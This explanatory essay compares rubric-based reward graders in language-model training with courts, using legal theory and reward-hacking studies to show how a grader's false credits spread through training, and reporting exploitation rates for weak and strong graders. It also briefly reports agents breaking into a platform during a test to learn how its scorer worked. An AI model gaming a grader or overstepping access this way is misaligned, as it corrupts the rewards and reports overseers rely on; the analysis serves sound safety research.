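# Courts and AI reward graders: where the comparison breaks down

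## What a reward grader does and why it is compared to a court

A reward grader is a language model that scores another language model's answers during reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from a mechanical check, such as comparing the final result with the correct one or running the code against tests. No such check exists for medical advice or an explanation of why a chemical reaction stalls, so developers write down what a good answer should contain and have a second model decide whether each answer contains it.

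A reward grader's task resembles a judge's. Both must decide whether a rule that someone else wrote in ordinary language covers a case the writer didn't foresee. Lawyers and computer scientists have noticed the resemblance, and several propose that AI developers borrow the practices courts use to limit error and arbitrary decisions.

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*, which is unrelated to company or government policy. The *rubric* is the list of weighted written criteria for a good answer. A *verdict* is one decision by the grader, usually on whether an answer meets a single criterion, and the *reward* is the number calculated from all the verdicts on that answer. Researchers also call the grader a judge, a verifier or a reward model.

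### One training step

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) describes a fairly plain version of the method. The team, at the data company Scale AI, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts, with five passes through each set. Each prompt has its own rubric. The rubrics for 500 prompts that the team analyzed contained 12,956 criteria, or about 26 per prompt.

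A step starts with a prompt, and the policy writes several answers to it. The answers differ because the policy picks its words partly at random. The policy receives only the prompt, not the rubric. For each answer, the grader receives the whole rubric in one message and returns a short explanation and a yes or no for every criterion. If a criterion has several parts, the instructions generally tell the grader to return a yes only if the answer satisfies all of them.

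The verdicts then go into a formula. Write $w_k$ for the weight of criterion $k$, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the grader's verdict is yes and 0 if it is no. Positive weights mark things an answer should have, negative weights things it should avoid. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The reward is the combined weight of the good things present and the bad things absent, divided by the total weight of all the good and bad things, so it always falls between 0 and 1.

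Suppose a parent asks how to treat a four-year-old's fever, and the policy writes four answers. An invented rubric has three criteria: whether the answer names the warning signs that call for a doctor (weight 5), whether it gives a paracetamol dose by body weight (weight 3), and whether it recommends aspirin, which doctors avoid giving to feverish children (weight −2).

| Answer | Warning signs (5) | Dose by weight (3) | Recommends aspirin (−2) | Reward |
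|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no | 0.7 |
| B | yes | yes | no | 1.0 |
| C | no | yes | no | 0.5 |
| D | no | no | no | 0.2 |

For answer A the sum is (5 × 1 + 3 × 0 + 2 × 1) / 10 = 0.7. Answer D contains nothing useful and still earns 0.2, simply for leaving aspirin out. (In the data that Mahmoud and colleagues used, all the weights are positive, so the second sum vanishes and the reward is just the share of the weight that the grader credited.)

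The step ends with an update to the policy. The team used Group Relative Policy Optimization, a standard algorithm that compares each answer with the others written for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward, 0.6, from each reward and divides by the group's spread, about 0.29. This gives roughly +0.34 for A, +1.37 for B, −0.34 for C and −1.37 for D. A's result is positive only because the other answers averaged less than its reward of 0.7. The algorithm then changes the policy's weights, the millions or billions of internal numbers that determine its output, so that the wording of A and B becomes more probable and the wording of C and D less probable.

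Now change one verdict. Answer A has a sentence advising "a suitable amount of paracetamol for the child's size", and the grader accepts this as a dose. That is a false credit, a verdict that a criterion is met when it is not. A's reward goes up to 1.0 and the group average to 0.675, so A and B now stand level, each 0.325 above it. The vague sentence earns exactly as much as the real dose, and the answer with the real dose has lost part of its lead. Nothing in the arithmetic marks the mistake. Mahmoud and colleagues could count mistakes of this sort only because they had three stronger models judge the same answers again, outside the training loop, where their verdicts changed nobody's reward. (With the weaker of their two training graders, such mistakes made up a growing share of the new credits.)

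### Legislature, court, party, enforcement

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) develops the legal comparison in detail. It starts from Constitutional AI, a training method that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022, in which people write a list of principles, the "constitution", and models do most of the remaining work.

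The method has two phases. In the first, a model trained only for helpfulness responds to requests that invite harmful replies. A copy of the model criticises each reply under one principle drawn at random, the model rewrites the reply, and the cycle repeats with a new principle each time. Developers then train a fresh model on the rewritten replies. In the second phase, this new model produces pairs of answers, and another model (or the same one acting as critic) picks the answer that better follows a randomly drawn principle. Developers use those choices for reinforcement learning. The second phase resembles the rubric loop, but the critic chooses between two answers under one broad principle, while a rubric grader gives a yes or no on each of about two dozen narrow criteria.

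He and colleagues divide this process into three stages and compare each to a function of the American legal system. They compare writing the principles to legislation or agency rulemaking, criticising and ranking answers to adjudication, and updating the model's weights to enforcement. They call the first comparison very rough and the last one loose.

In this comparison, whoever writes the grader's constitution or rubric corresponds to the legislature. Anthropic's researchers drew up the original constitution ad hoc, for research purposes. In a later project, around 1,000 American adults submitted over 1,100 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. He and colleagues object that neither process left anything like a legislative history, the record of drafts and debates that a court can consult when a statute is unclear. Rubrics resemble statutes even less. Mahmoud and colleagues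 took theirs from RubricHub, a collection that an automated process generates from reference answers, so models did much of the drafting. Each of these rubrics also governs a single prompt, while a statute ordinarily covers a class of cases, most of which haven't happened yet when it passes.

The grader is more like a court because it applies a text it did not write to facts it did not choose, and it has room to interpret that text. As He and colleagues point out, a model applying a principle such as "minimize harm" may count only physical injury or may also count hurt feelings and damaged reputations, and it may switch between the two readings without warning.

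"Enforcement" is the legal term that fits reward grading least well. A fine leaves the offender the same person, able to weigh the next offence against the next fine, whereas a weight update changes the model's policy itself. The update also reinforces whatever interpretation of the rule the grader used, because the training algorithm receives only the reward and has no separate access to what the rule's author meant.

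He and colleagues do not cast the trained model as a party to the case. But if the grader is the court, the model is the natural candidate, because its conduct is under examination and the consequences fall on it. Unlike a typical litigant, the model in the rubric loop has not read the rule, faces no opponent, makes no argument beyond its answer, and receives a number instead of a judgment. It also returns to the same court repeatedly, slightly changed each time by the previous rulings.

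### When the trained model is the judge

A second comparison between law and AI is described in much the same way, but it treats the trained model, rather than the reward grader, as the judge. Caputo makes this comparison in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Yale Journal of Law & Technology, 2025), writing that such models are "actually acting like judges". A judge decides a new case by extending the pattern of earlier decisions, and a language model answers a new prompt by extending the patterns in its training data. The training data corresponds to precedent, and the later finetuning that steers a model towards particular values corresponds to the few precedents directly on point.

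Caputo then discusses two legal theorists' views on what a judge should do when existing rules don't settle a case. Ronald Dworkin held that the judge should choose the reading that fits past decisions and shows them in their best moral light. Caputo compares this to Constitutional AI, which uses broad principles. Cass Sunstein preferred analogy from particular cases, on which people can often agree even when they disagree about the theory behind them. Caputo compares this to a University of Washington project that collects worked cases, with expert opinion on them, to guide models.

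If the grader is the judge, the trained model goes from being the judge to being a party before the court, and the central concern changes too. Caputo asks how a society can constrain a powerful decision-maker that will face situations nobody foresaw. Anyone who builds a grader has that problem and must also deal with a trained model that adapts to every grade.

The two comparisons are easy to confuse because Constitutional AI contains both kinds of judge. Caputo explains that a second AI ranks the answers there, which he sees as a difficulty because developers must now align two models instead of one and can oversee the model they care about only through the other. He calls this "alignment by proxy". He and his colleagues also move between the two comparisons. In their opening example, GPT-4 operates a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics and, when told of a deadly epidemic outside,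 locks a couple in the lift for their own safety. That model is interpreting its own rules, as Caputo's judge does. When they discuss adjudication itself, the interpreter is the model that criticises and ranks answers.

Some of Caputo's claims apply equally to the grader. Drawing on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, he argues that a rule in ordinary language has a clear core and an uncertain edge. It may be unclear whether "no vehicles in the park" covers a bicycle, or whether "a suitable amount" satisfies "gives a dose". More drafting moves the edge but doesn't remove it. His advice that principles should get their content from approved examples also transfers, at least as a proposal, since a developer can give decided cases to a grader as easily as to any other model. His complaint that small groups inside AI companies choose the principles transfers too, because it concerns who writes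 the rules, regardless of who judges. He also discusses graders directly, suggesting that a single AI reviewer might apply a principle more evenly than a crowd of human reviewers who get tired and understand the words differently, though readings at the edge of a word's meaning may be lost.

Caputo's comparison of training data to precedent does not apply to the rubric loop. There, the grader's verdict in one case has no influence on its later verdicts, because the grader does not change and each message it receives contains only the case at hand. The verdicts shape only the policy, the model being trained. So the finetuning that Caputo likens to a body of precedent corresponds here to educating the litigant.

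### What supporters hope to borrow

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider programme. Two of its seventeen authors also worked on the paper by He and colleagues, so these three works are less independent than they may look. The survey describes three ways of using law in AI. Developers can train systems to obey legal rules, such as the law against fraud. They can adapt legal methods of interpretation to guide how a system reads its instructions. Or they can model structures of trust and oversight on legal institutions. A proposal to make a grader more like a court falls under the second and third.

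The survey mostly praises law for its procedure. Courts test a rule in disputes over real facts, and their rulings accumulate, so the rule becomes more complete with use. Interpretive methods limit what a judge may plausibly read into a text. The public can, at least in principle, observe and take part in lawmaking, while many of the reward models behind widely used AI systems are not publicly available. The survey also argues that giving reasons makes a decision more legitimate and partly makes up for the public's inability to watch officials in real time. This second benefit explains much of the appeal of giving reasons in AI, since nobody can read every decision a model makes.

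Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound" to be combined with other methods, and they concede that current techniques for identifying a model's reasons are often unreliable.

He and colleagues argue that legal systems have institutions to contain ambiguity, while current pipelines for training AI systems have no comparable protections. They note that vague wording can be useful in law because it lets a statute cover circumstances its drafters could not predict. Whether the vagueness is worth having depends on the institutions available to catch a bad reading, and a training pipeline without them takes on the risk of vague rules with little of the benefit. They propose redrafting unclear rules and telling graders which interpretive method to use, and report that both made graders' judgments more consistent.

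Five safeguards come up repeatedly in this literature. Judges give written reasons. Precedent ties a court to its earlier rulings. Rules must be public and clear enough to guide conduct, and American courts can strike down a statute that is too vague. A losing party can appeal to a higher court. Those who make and apply the law are accountable through elections, judicial review and public records. The rubric loop already has something that looks like written reasons, since the grader writes an explanation beside each verdict.

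## Whether a grader's verdict can be wrong

Appeal, precedent and the other safeguards that courts use all presuppose that a decision can be mistaken. It isn't obvious that a reward grader's verdict can be. In the fever example, the grader accepted "a suitable amount" as a dose, and training then changed the policy just as if the answer had earned that credit. Anyone who reads the answer will call the verdict wrong, but if the mistake makes no difference to how training proceeds, it is fair to ask what calling it wrong adds.

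Lawyers have argued about a similar puzzle for more than a century, because a highest court's rulings also take effect whether or not they are right.

### Holmes's bad man

The sceptical side of that argument usually starts from *The Path of the Law* (1897), a lecture by Oliver Wendell Holmes, an American judge who later joined the US Supreme Court. Holmes advised anyone who wants to know the law and nothing else to look at it as a bad man would. The bad man ignores his neighbours' ethics but wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. He cares about what the courts of Massachusetts are likely to do, not whether their judgments follow from sound principles. Holmes largely agreed with him, and used "the law" to mean "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact".

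On this view, a legal duty is a prediction. The duty to keep a contract means only that you will have to pay damages if you break it. The bad man also sees no difference between being fined for an act and being taxed the same amount for it.

The reward formula treats prohibitions in just this way. In the fever rubric, recommending aspirin has a weight of −2. An answer that names the warning signs, gives the dose and also recommends aspirin earns (5 + 3 + 0) / 10 = 0.8. That beats the 0.7 of the original answer A, which names the warning signs and leaves aspirin out. Whoever wrote the rubric may have meant "never recommend aspirin to a feverish child", but the arithmetic turns this into a charge of 0.2. (A developer could set the whole reward to zero whenever aspirin appears. The bad man would say that the price had gone up.)

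Holmes asked his listeners to set morality aside for a moment so that they could learn the law as a business, not out of cynicism. Luban (1997), in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, warns that later generations read their own doctrines into the lecture, and that Holmes's taste for radical rhetoric made him overstate his conclusions. So the bad man is best taken here as a device for isolating one way of looking at rules.

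According to *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay* (Shaw, 2013), nineteenth-century formalists held that a skilled lawyer could reason from legal sources to a determinate answer, and the legal realists of the early twentieth century replied that judges in fact have enormous power of choice. In its boldest form, the realist view is that a statute is only a source of law until a court applies it, and that the law is whatever the courts say it is.

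### Hart's scorer

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, chapter 7 of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart grants the realists their strongest point, that once a supreme court has ruled, saying it was wrong changes nobody's rights or duties. He denies that this makes the court infallible, and uses the example of a game to explain why.

Suppose cricket players keep score themselves, each applying the scoring rule as best he can, and mostly agree on the total. Then they appoint a scorer and make his rulings final. In one sense the score is now whatever the scorer says it is, so if he records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts. But the scoring rule hasn't changed, and the scorer's duty is to apply it. A player who gets a different total is applying the same rule, but his total is unofficial and doesn't affect the result.

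Hart contrasts cricket, where the scorer's rulings are final but he can still make mistakes, with an imaginary game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is whatever the scorer decides. A player who states the score in that game can only be predicting the scorer's announcement. The scorer has nothing to get right or wrong, so it makes no sense to ask whether he is fallible.

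The two games differ in that the cricket rule has a core of settled meaning and people treat it as a standard. Hart calls this attitude the internal point of view. Shapiro (2006), in *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, argues that the name misleads many readers because it sounds like the view of any insider. Holmes's bad man is an insider, but he doesn't accept the rule. On Shapiro's reading, to accept a rule is to be disposed to follow it, to criticise people who break it, to treat such criticism as legitimate, and to express it in words such as "ought" and "wrong". The motive doesn't matter, so a judge who applies the law only to collect a salary accepts it in this sense.

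Hart adds that even successful prediction often depends on people accepting the rules. We can predict that chess players will move the bishop diagonally because they treat the rule as binding. In the same way, the bad man can predict what courts will do largely because judges, unlike him, treat the law as binding.

### The case for realism about graders

Hart's reply suggests an argument that graders are in a different position from courts:

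1. A final ruling can be wrong only if the participants accept the rule as a standard that exists apart from the ruling.
2. In reinforcement learning, the weight update carries the reward and not the rule.
3. For the purposes of training, then, the grader's verdict is the rule, and realism describes grading better than it describes courts.

The claim about the weight update can be checked against the algorithm. Write $y_1,\dots,y_n$ for the answers to a prompt $x$, $R_i$ for the reward of answer $y_i$, and $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ for the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ produces that answer. Leaving out some refinements that keep each step small, Group Relative Policy Optimization changes the weights in proportion to

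$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the average and the spread of the rewards in the group. The gradient, written with $\nabla_\theta$, is the direction in which the weights must move to make an answer more probable. The fraction sets how far they move and whether they move towards that answer or away from it. The rubric appears nowhere in the formula, and can affect the sum only through the rewards.

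In the example of the four fever answers, the grader wrongly credited A's "suitable amount" as a dose, and the rewards were 1.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2. If the rubric had replaced the dose criterion with a laxer one, "mentions paracetamol and the child's size or weight", A, B and C would have met it and D would have failed. The rewards would have been the same, so the weights would have changed in exactly the same way. Nothing in the policy afterwards could show whether the grader had misapplied the strict rule or correctly applied the lax one.

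Hart thinks it plain from observation that many ordinary citizens use the law as a guide and don't merely forecast sanctions. That fact is also missing in the policy's case. Shapiro recalls Hart's example of a "puzzled man", who is willing to do what the law requires if someone will tell him what it is. In the rubric loop that Mahmoud and colleagues used, the policy isn't given the rubric, so even a perfectly willing policy would have only its rewards to go on. The policy isn't quite like the bad man either, because he studies the forecasts and then decides what to do, whereas the update changes the policy without any decision on its part.

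The argument's opening premise is too strong, however. Shapiro points out that Hart did not require everyone to accept the rules. Legal officials, at least, must be committed to them, but if they are, a country full of bad men could still have a legal system. So grading doesn't become scorer's discretion just because the policy has no information about the rubric. The argument must also account for the designers and the grader, whose roles are closer to those of legal officials, and for policies that have learned the rule's text.

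### Designers who can see the mistake

The people running the training clearly have a standard by which the grader's verdict can be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues could count false credits because they used three stronger models as a reference panel. In Hart's game of "scorer's discretion", where the score is whatever the scorer says it is, there would have been no false credits to count. Like Hart's players after a scorer has been appointed, the panel applies the scoring rule unofficially, and its verdicts don't change the result.

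This is enough to make "false credit" a meaningful term. It also gives the designers a reason to replace the grader or rewrite the rubric. If they have saved an earlier copy of the policy, they can go back to it and train again, which is a more thorough remedy than most legislatures have against a bad judgment. But they have to intervene from outside the training loop, and until someone notices the mistake, every update follows the grader's verdict.

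It can also be unclear which standard the designers hold. An automated process generated the rubrics in that experiment, so quite possibly no person had read a given criterion before the grader applied it. The designers may accept "give sound medical advice" as a standard but have no view on criterion 14 of prompt 8,000. The grader can then apply the criterion correctly and still reward bad advice.

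Sometimes a grader's designers have no view on a case because they haven't thought of it. In Hart's example, a rule bans vehicles from a park, and a child arrives with an electric toy car. The people who made the rule wanted quiet and were willing to exclude motor cars to get it. They had never weighed quiet against children's pleasure in toy cars, so their aim was indeterminate on this point until somebody chose. Similarly, a grader's designer would immediately reject an answer that gives the dose as "a suitable amount", but an answer that gives the usual dose "for an average four-year-old" is harder to judge, because it states a number and implies a weight. Until the designers decide, a yes on that answer is neither plainly right nor plainly wrong, and Hart would say the same of a judge's ruling on a case that a statute doesn't clearly cover.

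### Policies trained on the text

In some training methods, the rule reaches the policy by a route other than the reward, contrary to the argument's assumption that it never reaches the policy at all. This is partly true of the first phase of Constitutional AI, where the model learns from replies that a written principle has shaped. OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", described in December 2024, uses the text more directly. Developers put the relevant safety rules in a model's prompt and have it write reasoning that refers to them. They then delete the rules from the prompt and train the policy on the reasoning and the answer. The policy learns to recall and use the rules without having them in its prompt. Reinforcement learning follows, with a grader that has the rules in its own prompt.

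A policy trained like this might pass some of Hart's tests for accepting a rule. He thought a person could follow a rule without consciously consulting it. An adult who moves a chess piece correctly without thinking is still following the rules, unlike a baby who happens to push the piece to the right square. The main difference is that the adult, if challenged, would cite the rule to justify the move, and would criticise other people's illegal moves. A policy that has learned only from rewards is closer to the baby, but one that recalls the specification, cites it and uses it to find fault with other answers has at least the outward dispositions that Shapiro describes. Hart allowed that people can fake such dispositions, and he thought the tests for pretence were fallible but not hopeless.

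Prior training on a specification gives a policy a standard apart from the grader's verdicts, but this has two limits. First, a policy can know the text and use it only to predict the grader, as Holmes's "bad man" reads statutes to predict what courts will do. Second, reinforcement learning continues after the policy has learned the text, and wherever the specification and the grader disagree, the reward follows the grader. A litigant who respects the law can go on respecting it after losing a case unfairly, but a policy that follows the specification to an answer the grader marks down becomes slightly less likely to give such an answer again. If the grader agrees with the text nearly all the time, the same process should strengthen whatever the policy learned from it. How long the standard survives therefore depends on the grader.

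### The grader as an official

The strongest reply to the argument is that the grader applies a rule, while the scorer in Hart's game of "scorer's discretion" consults none. The grader receives the rubric with every answer, and its verdicts depend on what the rubric contains. If the criterion changes from paracetamol to ibuprofen, the verdicts change too. Hart observed that the prediction theory can't explain a court's own statements about the law, because a judge deciding a case isn't trying to guess what he himself will decide. Likewise, a grader that returns a yes for "gives a dose by body weight" is applying the criterion, well or badly, rather than predicting its own verdict.

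It is less clear whether the grader *accepts* the criterion. Shapiro's account requires little in the way of motive, and the grader is disposed to conform, but most of the criticism that acceptance involves is missing. Hart wrote that the rules binding judges exist only because most judges adhere to them and because a large majority would treat a departure as wrong. A lone grader has no colleagues to criticise or be criticised by, so any criticism has to come from the designers. Together, the grader and the designers can supply roughly what Hart asked of officials, provided the designers are paying attention.

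This reply explains why rubric training works. If the grader's verdicts mostly track the rubric, a policy is usually most likely to get a high reward by writing what the rubric asks for, even if it has never seen the rubric. Similarly, the bad man obeys most of the law because he predicts that courts will mostly follow it.

Hart also says that cricket survives an occasional absurd ruling, but if such rulings become frequent and the players accept them, the game becomes "scorer's discretion". He pictured this happening because the scorer changes, for instance through drink or bad faith. In training, the share of wrong rulings can grow while the grader stays the same, because the policy changes and gives it different answers to grade. The rising share of false credits that Mahmoud and colleagues found with their weaker grader looks like an example. Hart doesn't say how frequent absurd rulings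 must be before the game changes, and any figure for a training run would be arbitrary.

So the conclusion about realism holds only in a narrower form than the numbered argument gives it. A grader's verdict can be wrong, and the designers can coherently say so, but training updates the policy on a wrong verdict exactly as it would on a right one. Realism therefore correctly describes what the policy learns from reward but is mistaken about what the grader is doing. This concedes more to the realists than Hart had to concede for courts, because most people still know the rule after a bad ruling.

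### How much discretion the grader has

Even a grader that follows the rubric faithfully sometimes has to choose, and lawyers call this room for choice discretion. Hart thought discretion was respectable, and in a 1956 essay that Shaw found in the Harvard archives, Hart described it as a reasoned choice under constraint, somewhere between acting on whim and applying a rule mechanically.

Dworkin (1967), in *The Model of Rules*, divided discretion into kinds, which Shiner (2011), in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, sets out with Dworkin's army examples. If a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol, the sergeant has weak discretion, because he must use judgment to carry out the order. Dworkin also calls discretion weak when no other official can review the decision and reverse it. Strong discretion is different: the lieutenant tells the sergeant to pick any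 five men he likes, and so sets no standard for the choice. (The sergeant should still be rational and fair about it. Strong discretion isn't a licence to do anything.)

Dworkin charged that theories like Hart's give judges strong discretion whenever the rules run out. Shiner rejects the charge, partly because Dworkin's army examples depend on a chain of command, in which someone above, such as a lieutenant, sets the standard and someone below applies it. That fits an agency using powers delegated by a legislature, but it fits common-law courts poorly. A court of appeal has to respect its own earlier decisions, and those decisions are part of the law, so no separate authority has the lieutenant's role.

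Whoever supplies the rubric has authority over the grader, which applies the rubric and adds nothing to it through its verdicts. Dworkin's scheme therefore suits graders better than the judges he designed it for. Under that scheme, the grader has weak discretion in the sense that it must use judgment, and how much depends on the rubric's wording. Shiner borrows the legal theorist Frederick Schauer's point that a parent who tells a child to go out and have fun hands over far more control than one who sets a boundary, a curfew and hourly phone calls. "Minimize harm" likewise leaves more to the grader than "gives a dose by body weight" does. In ordinary training, the grader also has discretion in the sense that nobody reviews its verdicts, though Shiner sets this sense aside as irrelevant to his dispute with Dworkin. The grader does not have strong discretion, because the rubric is an order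 and a verdict can fail to follow it.

The difference between weak and strong discretion shows only if somebody checks. Suppose one sergeant is told to take his most experienced men on patrol and another is told to take anyone. If both take five recruits, only the first has disobeyed, but a lieutenant who never asks who went won't know that. Similarly, without review, a grader with weak discretion can have the same effect on the policy as one with strong discretion.

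Hart described two ways in which law copes with standards too vague to apply directly. A legislature can require a "fair rate" and leave an agency to define it for each industry, with no penalties until the agency has done so. Or the law can require "reasonable care" and let courts judge afterwards, so people may learn what was required only after they have failed to do it. Where those rulings count as precedents, they make the standard more definite for the next person. A rubric grader scores the answer without waiting for a vague criterion to be defined, and its verdicts don't set precedents. The criterion therefore stays just as vague however many verdicts the grader gives, while the policy is rewarded according to a definition that nobody wrote down and that another grader might not share.

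## How training finds the readings a grader wrongly accepts

A court that misreads a statute harms one party and, if the ruling becomes a precedent, some later ones. Most litigants can do little to exploit such a mistake because they are in court only once. A policy in training returns to the same grader constantly, so it most resembles the few parties who go to court often.

### The party that keeps coming back

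Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, sorts the users of courts by how often they use them. A spouse in a divorce or the victim of a car accident is a "one-shotter". An insurance company, a prosecutor or a tax authority is a "repeat player". Repeat players have fought many similar cases and expect many more, have little at stake in any one of them, and can plan for the long run. Galanter treats the two types as ends of a scale and notes that some people, such as the destitute alcoholic, are constantly in court but gain almost nothing from it.

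Repeat players know the procedure, employ specialists and get to know the court's clerks. They can also "play for rules". A one-shotter wants to win the case, while a repeat player also cares how the ruling will affect its later cases. It can settle disputes likely to produce an unfavourable rule and fight those likely to produce a favourable one. Galanter cites a study of disputes between American car manufacturers and their dealers, in which a manufacturer could sensibly spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because it wanted a ruling to guide its future conduct. He expects precedent to tilt towards repeat players as a result, even without favouritism from judges.

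Galanter called his claims speculative. *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, by Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer, ranks his article as perhaps the most influential in the study of law and society, but Lempert objected in *A Classic at 25* that nobody had yet shown that repeat playing matters in litigation. The effect of repeat playing is easier to measure in an AI policy, because researchers can save copies of the policy during training and have other models judge its answers again.

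In a footnote, Galanter adds that playing for rules requires the result of one case to influence the next in a way the repeat player can predict. The rubric loop doesn't meet this condition, because its verdicts set no precedents, so a policy can't change the rules in its favour by winning. An insurance company tries to move the law towards its own interests, whereas training moves the policy towards whatever readings the grader already accepts, including the wrong ones.

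Training reinforces a wrongly credited answer whether or not the policy intends to exploit the grader, or even represents the grader or the rubric internally. An insurer, by contrast, must notice that a court is lenient on some point and then decide to use it. AI systems can also take a deliberate interest in a scorer. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scorer worked.

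The policy can also attempt the same prompt many times. Mahmoud and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt, which is rather like letting a litigant put 16 versions of its case to the same judge and keep whatever worked. A repeat player in court has to pay for each test case and accept the precedent if it loses.

Finally, rewards change the policy's weights directly, with no employee in between. Galanter points out that large organizations act through employees, whose interests can conflict with the organization's. Insurers sometimes fight big claims they ought to settle, because settling would damage the career of whoever agreed to it.

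### How a small false bonus spreads

A grader's mistakes don't all affect training in the same way. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a grader's score into three parts. With $q(y)$ for the true quality of answer $y$, the score is

$$r(y) = q(y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

The bias $B(y)$ is the part of the error that depends on features of the answer, such as its length, its tone or a closing claim that every requirement is met. The noise $\varepsilon$ varies randomly from one grading to the next, regardless of how the answer is written. Noise averages out over many answers, so it slows training but doesn't push the policy in any particular direction. Bias doesn't average out, because a policy can get the same extra reward again by writing the same sort of answer.

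How far a policy moves towards a bias depends on how tightly the developers hold it back. Reinforcement learning of this kind usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability of writing $y$, $\pi(y)$ is the trained policy's, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, training tries to maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

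The first sum is the average reward. The second, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the policy hasn't moved and grows as it departs from the starting model. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so $r(y)-\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ must have the same value for every answer. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

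where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now suppose that one type of answer earns a false bonus $b$ and that its scores are otherwise like everyone else's. Its odds, meaning its probability divided by the probability of everything else, grow by a factor of $e^{b/\beta}$.

Suppose the starting model writes an answer that touches on every topic a rubric might mention, without committing to a specific claim, once in a thousand times. Suppose also that such answers get a false bonus of 0.1, which is two or three false credits on a rubric with 26 equally weighted criteria. With $\beta = 0.02$, training multiplies their odds by $e^{0.1/0.02} = e^5$, or about 148. The odds rise from 1:999 to 148:999, so these answers now make up about 13% of all answers.

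| Penalty strength β | Factor on the odds | Share of answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | 96% |

Because only the ratio matters, doubling the bonus has the same effect as halving the penalty. A grader that looks only slightly generous can therefore change the policy almost completely. The bonus can also make worse answers more common. If the evasive answers are 0.04 worse in true quality, their net advantage is still 0.06, and at $\beta = 0.02$ they become about twenty times as likely, rising from 0.1% to 2%.

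The formula describes where training would end if it ran for long enough and could search everywhere. In practice the algorithm can reinforce only answers that the policy actually writes. With 12,519 medical prompts and 16 answers to each, a type that starts at 0.1% turns up about 200 times in one pass through the data, which is plenty. A type that starts at one in a billion will almost certainly never turn up, and then it does no harm that the grader would have accepted it. (The values of β in the table also can't be read straight across to a real run. Mahmoud and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of 0.01, but their algorithm first rescales each reward against the others in its group.)

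A false bonus earned on one prompt also affects the policy's answers to other prompts, because the same weights produce them all. An update that favours vague wording about paracetamol probably makes vague wording about antibiotics a little more likely. Since the policy never sees the rubrics, it can most easily pick up habits that win false credits under many of them.

### A weak grader and a strong one

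Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this effect in the ordinary mistakes of existing models. They first had several candidate graders judge answers that the untrained policy wrote to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, then compared the verdicts with the majority vote of a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They chose GPT-4o-mini as the weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one, each from near one end of the range of agreement with the panel. The strong grader costs much more to run, which is partly why developers still use weak ones.

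The team then trained a separate policy for each combination of grader and subject, with otherwise identical settings. Graders and panel members received the same instructions. Every 25 training steps, the team saved a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, and tested it on 300 prompts that weren't in the training data.

Their main measure is the exploitation rate. A criterion counts as newly credited if the training grader says yes at this checkpoint and said no at the one before. The new credit counts as incorrect if all three panel members say no. Let $N_k$ be 1 for a newly credited criterion and 0 otherwise, let $J_k$ be 1 if the panel unanimously rejects it and 0 otherwise, and let $w_k$ be the criterion's weight. Summed over all the test prompts,

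$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

The rate is 0 if each new credit had at least one supporter on the panel, and 1 if no new credit had any. Because one panel member's support is enough to keep a credit out of the count, even when the others disagree, the team regards its figures as lower bounds.

| Grader and subject | False credits before training (share of all verdicts) | False denials before training (share of all verdicts) | Exploitation rate during training (share of new credits) |
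|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, medical | 10.3% | 6.8% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | 19.8% | 4.4% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medical | 4.8% | 3.2% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 5.5% | 2.4% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise from 39% to 65% is the evidence that training made things worse, because both figures use the same measure. The 10.3% in the top row isn't directly comparable with the 65%. It is a share of all verdicts, and most verdicts on an untrained model's answers are "no". On a related set of 500 medical prompts, the untrained policy satisfied about 29% of the rubric by weight. If the weak grader missed 6.8 points of that and wrongly added 10.3, then roughly a third of its yes verdicts were false before training. The panel's voting rule also differs, because a majority was enough to establish a false credit before training, while the exploitation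 rate requires all three members to reject it.

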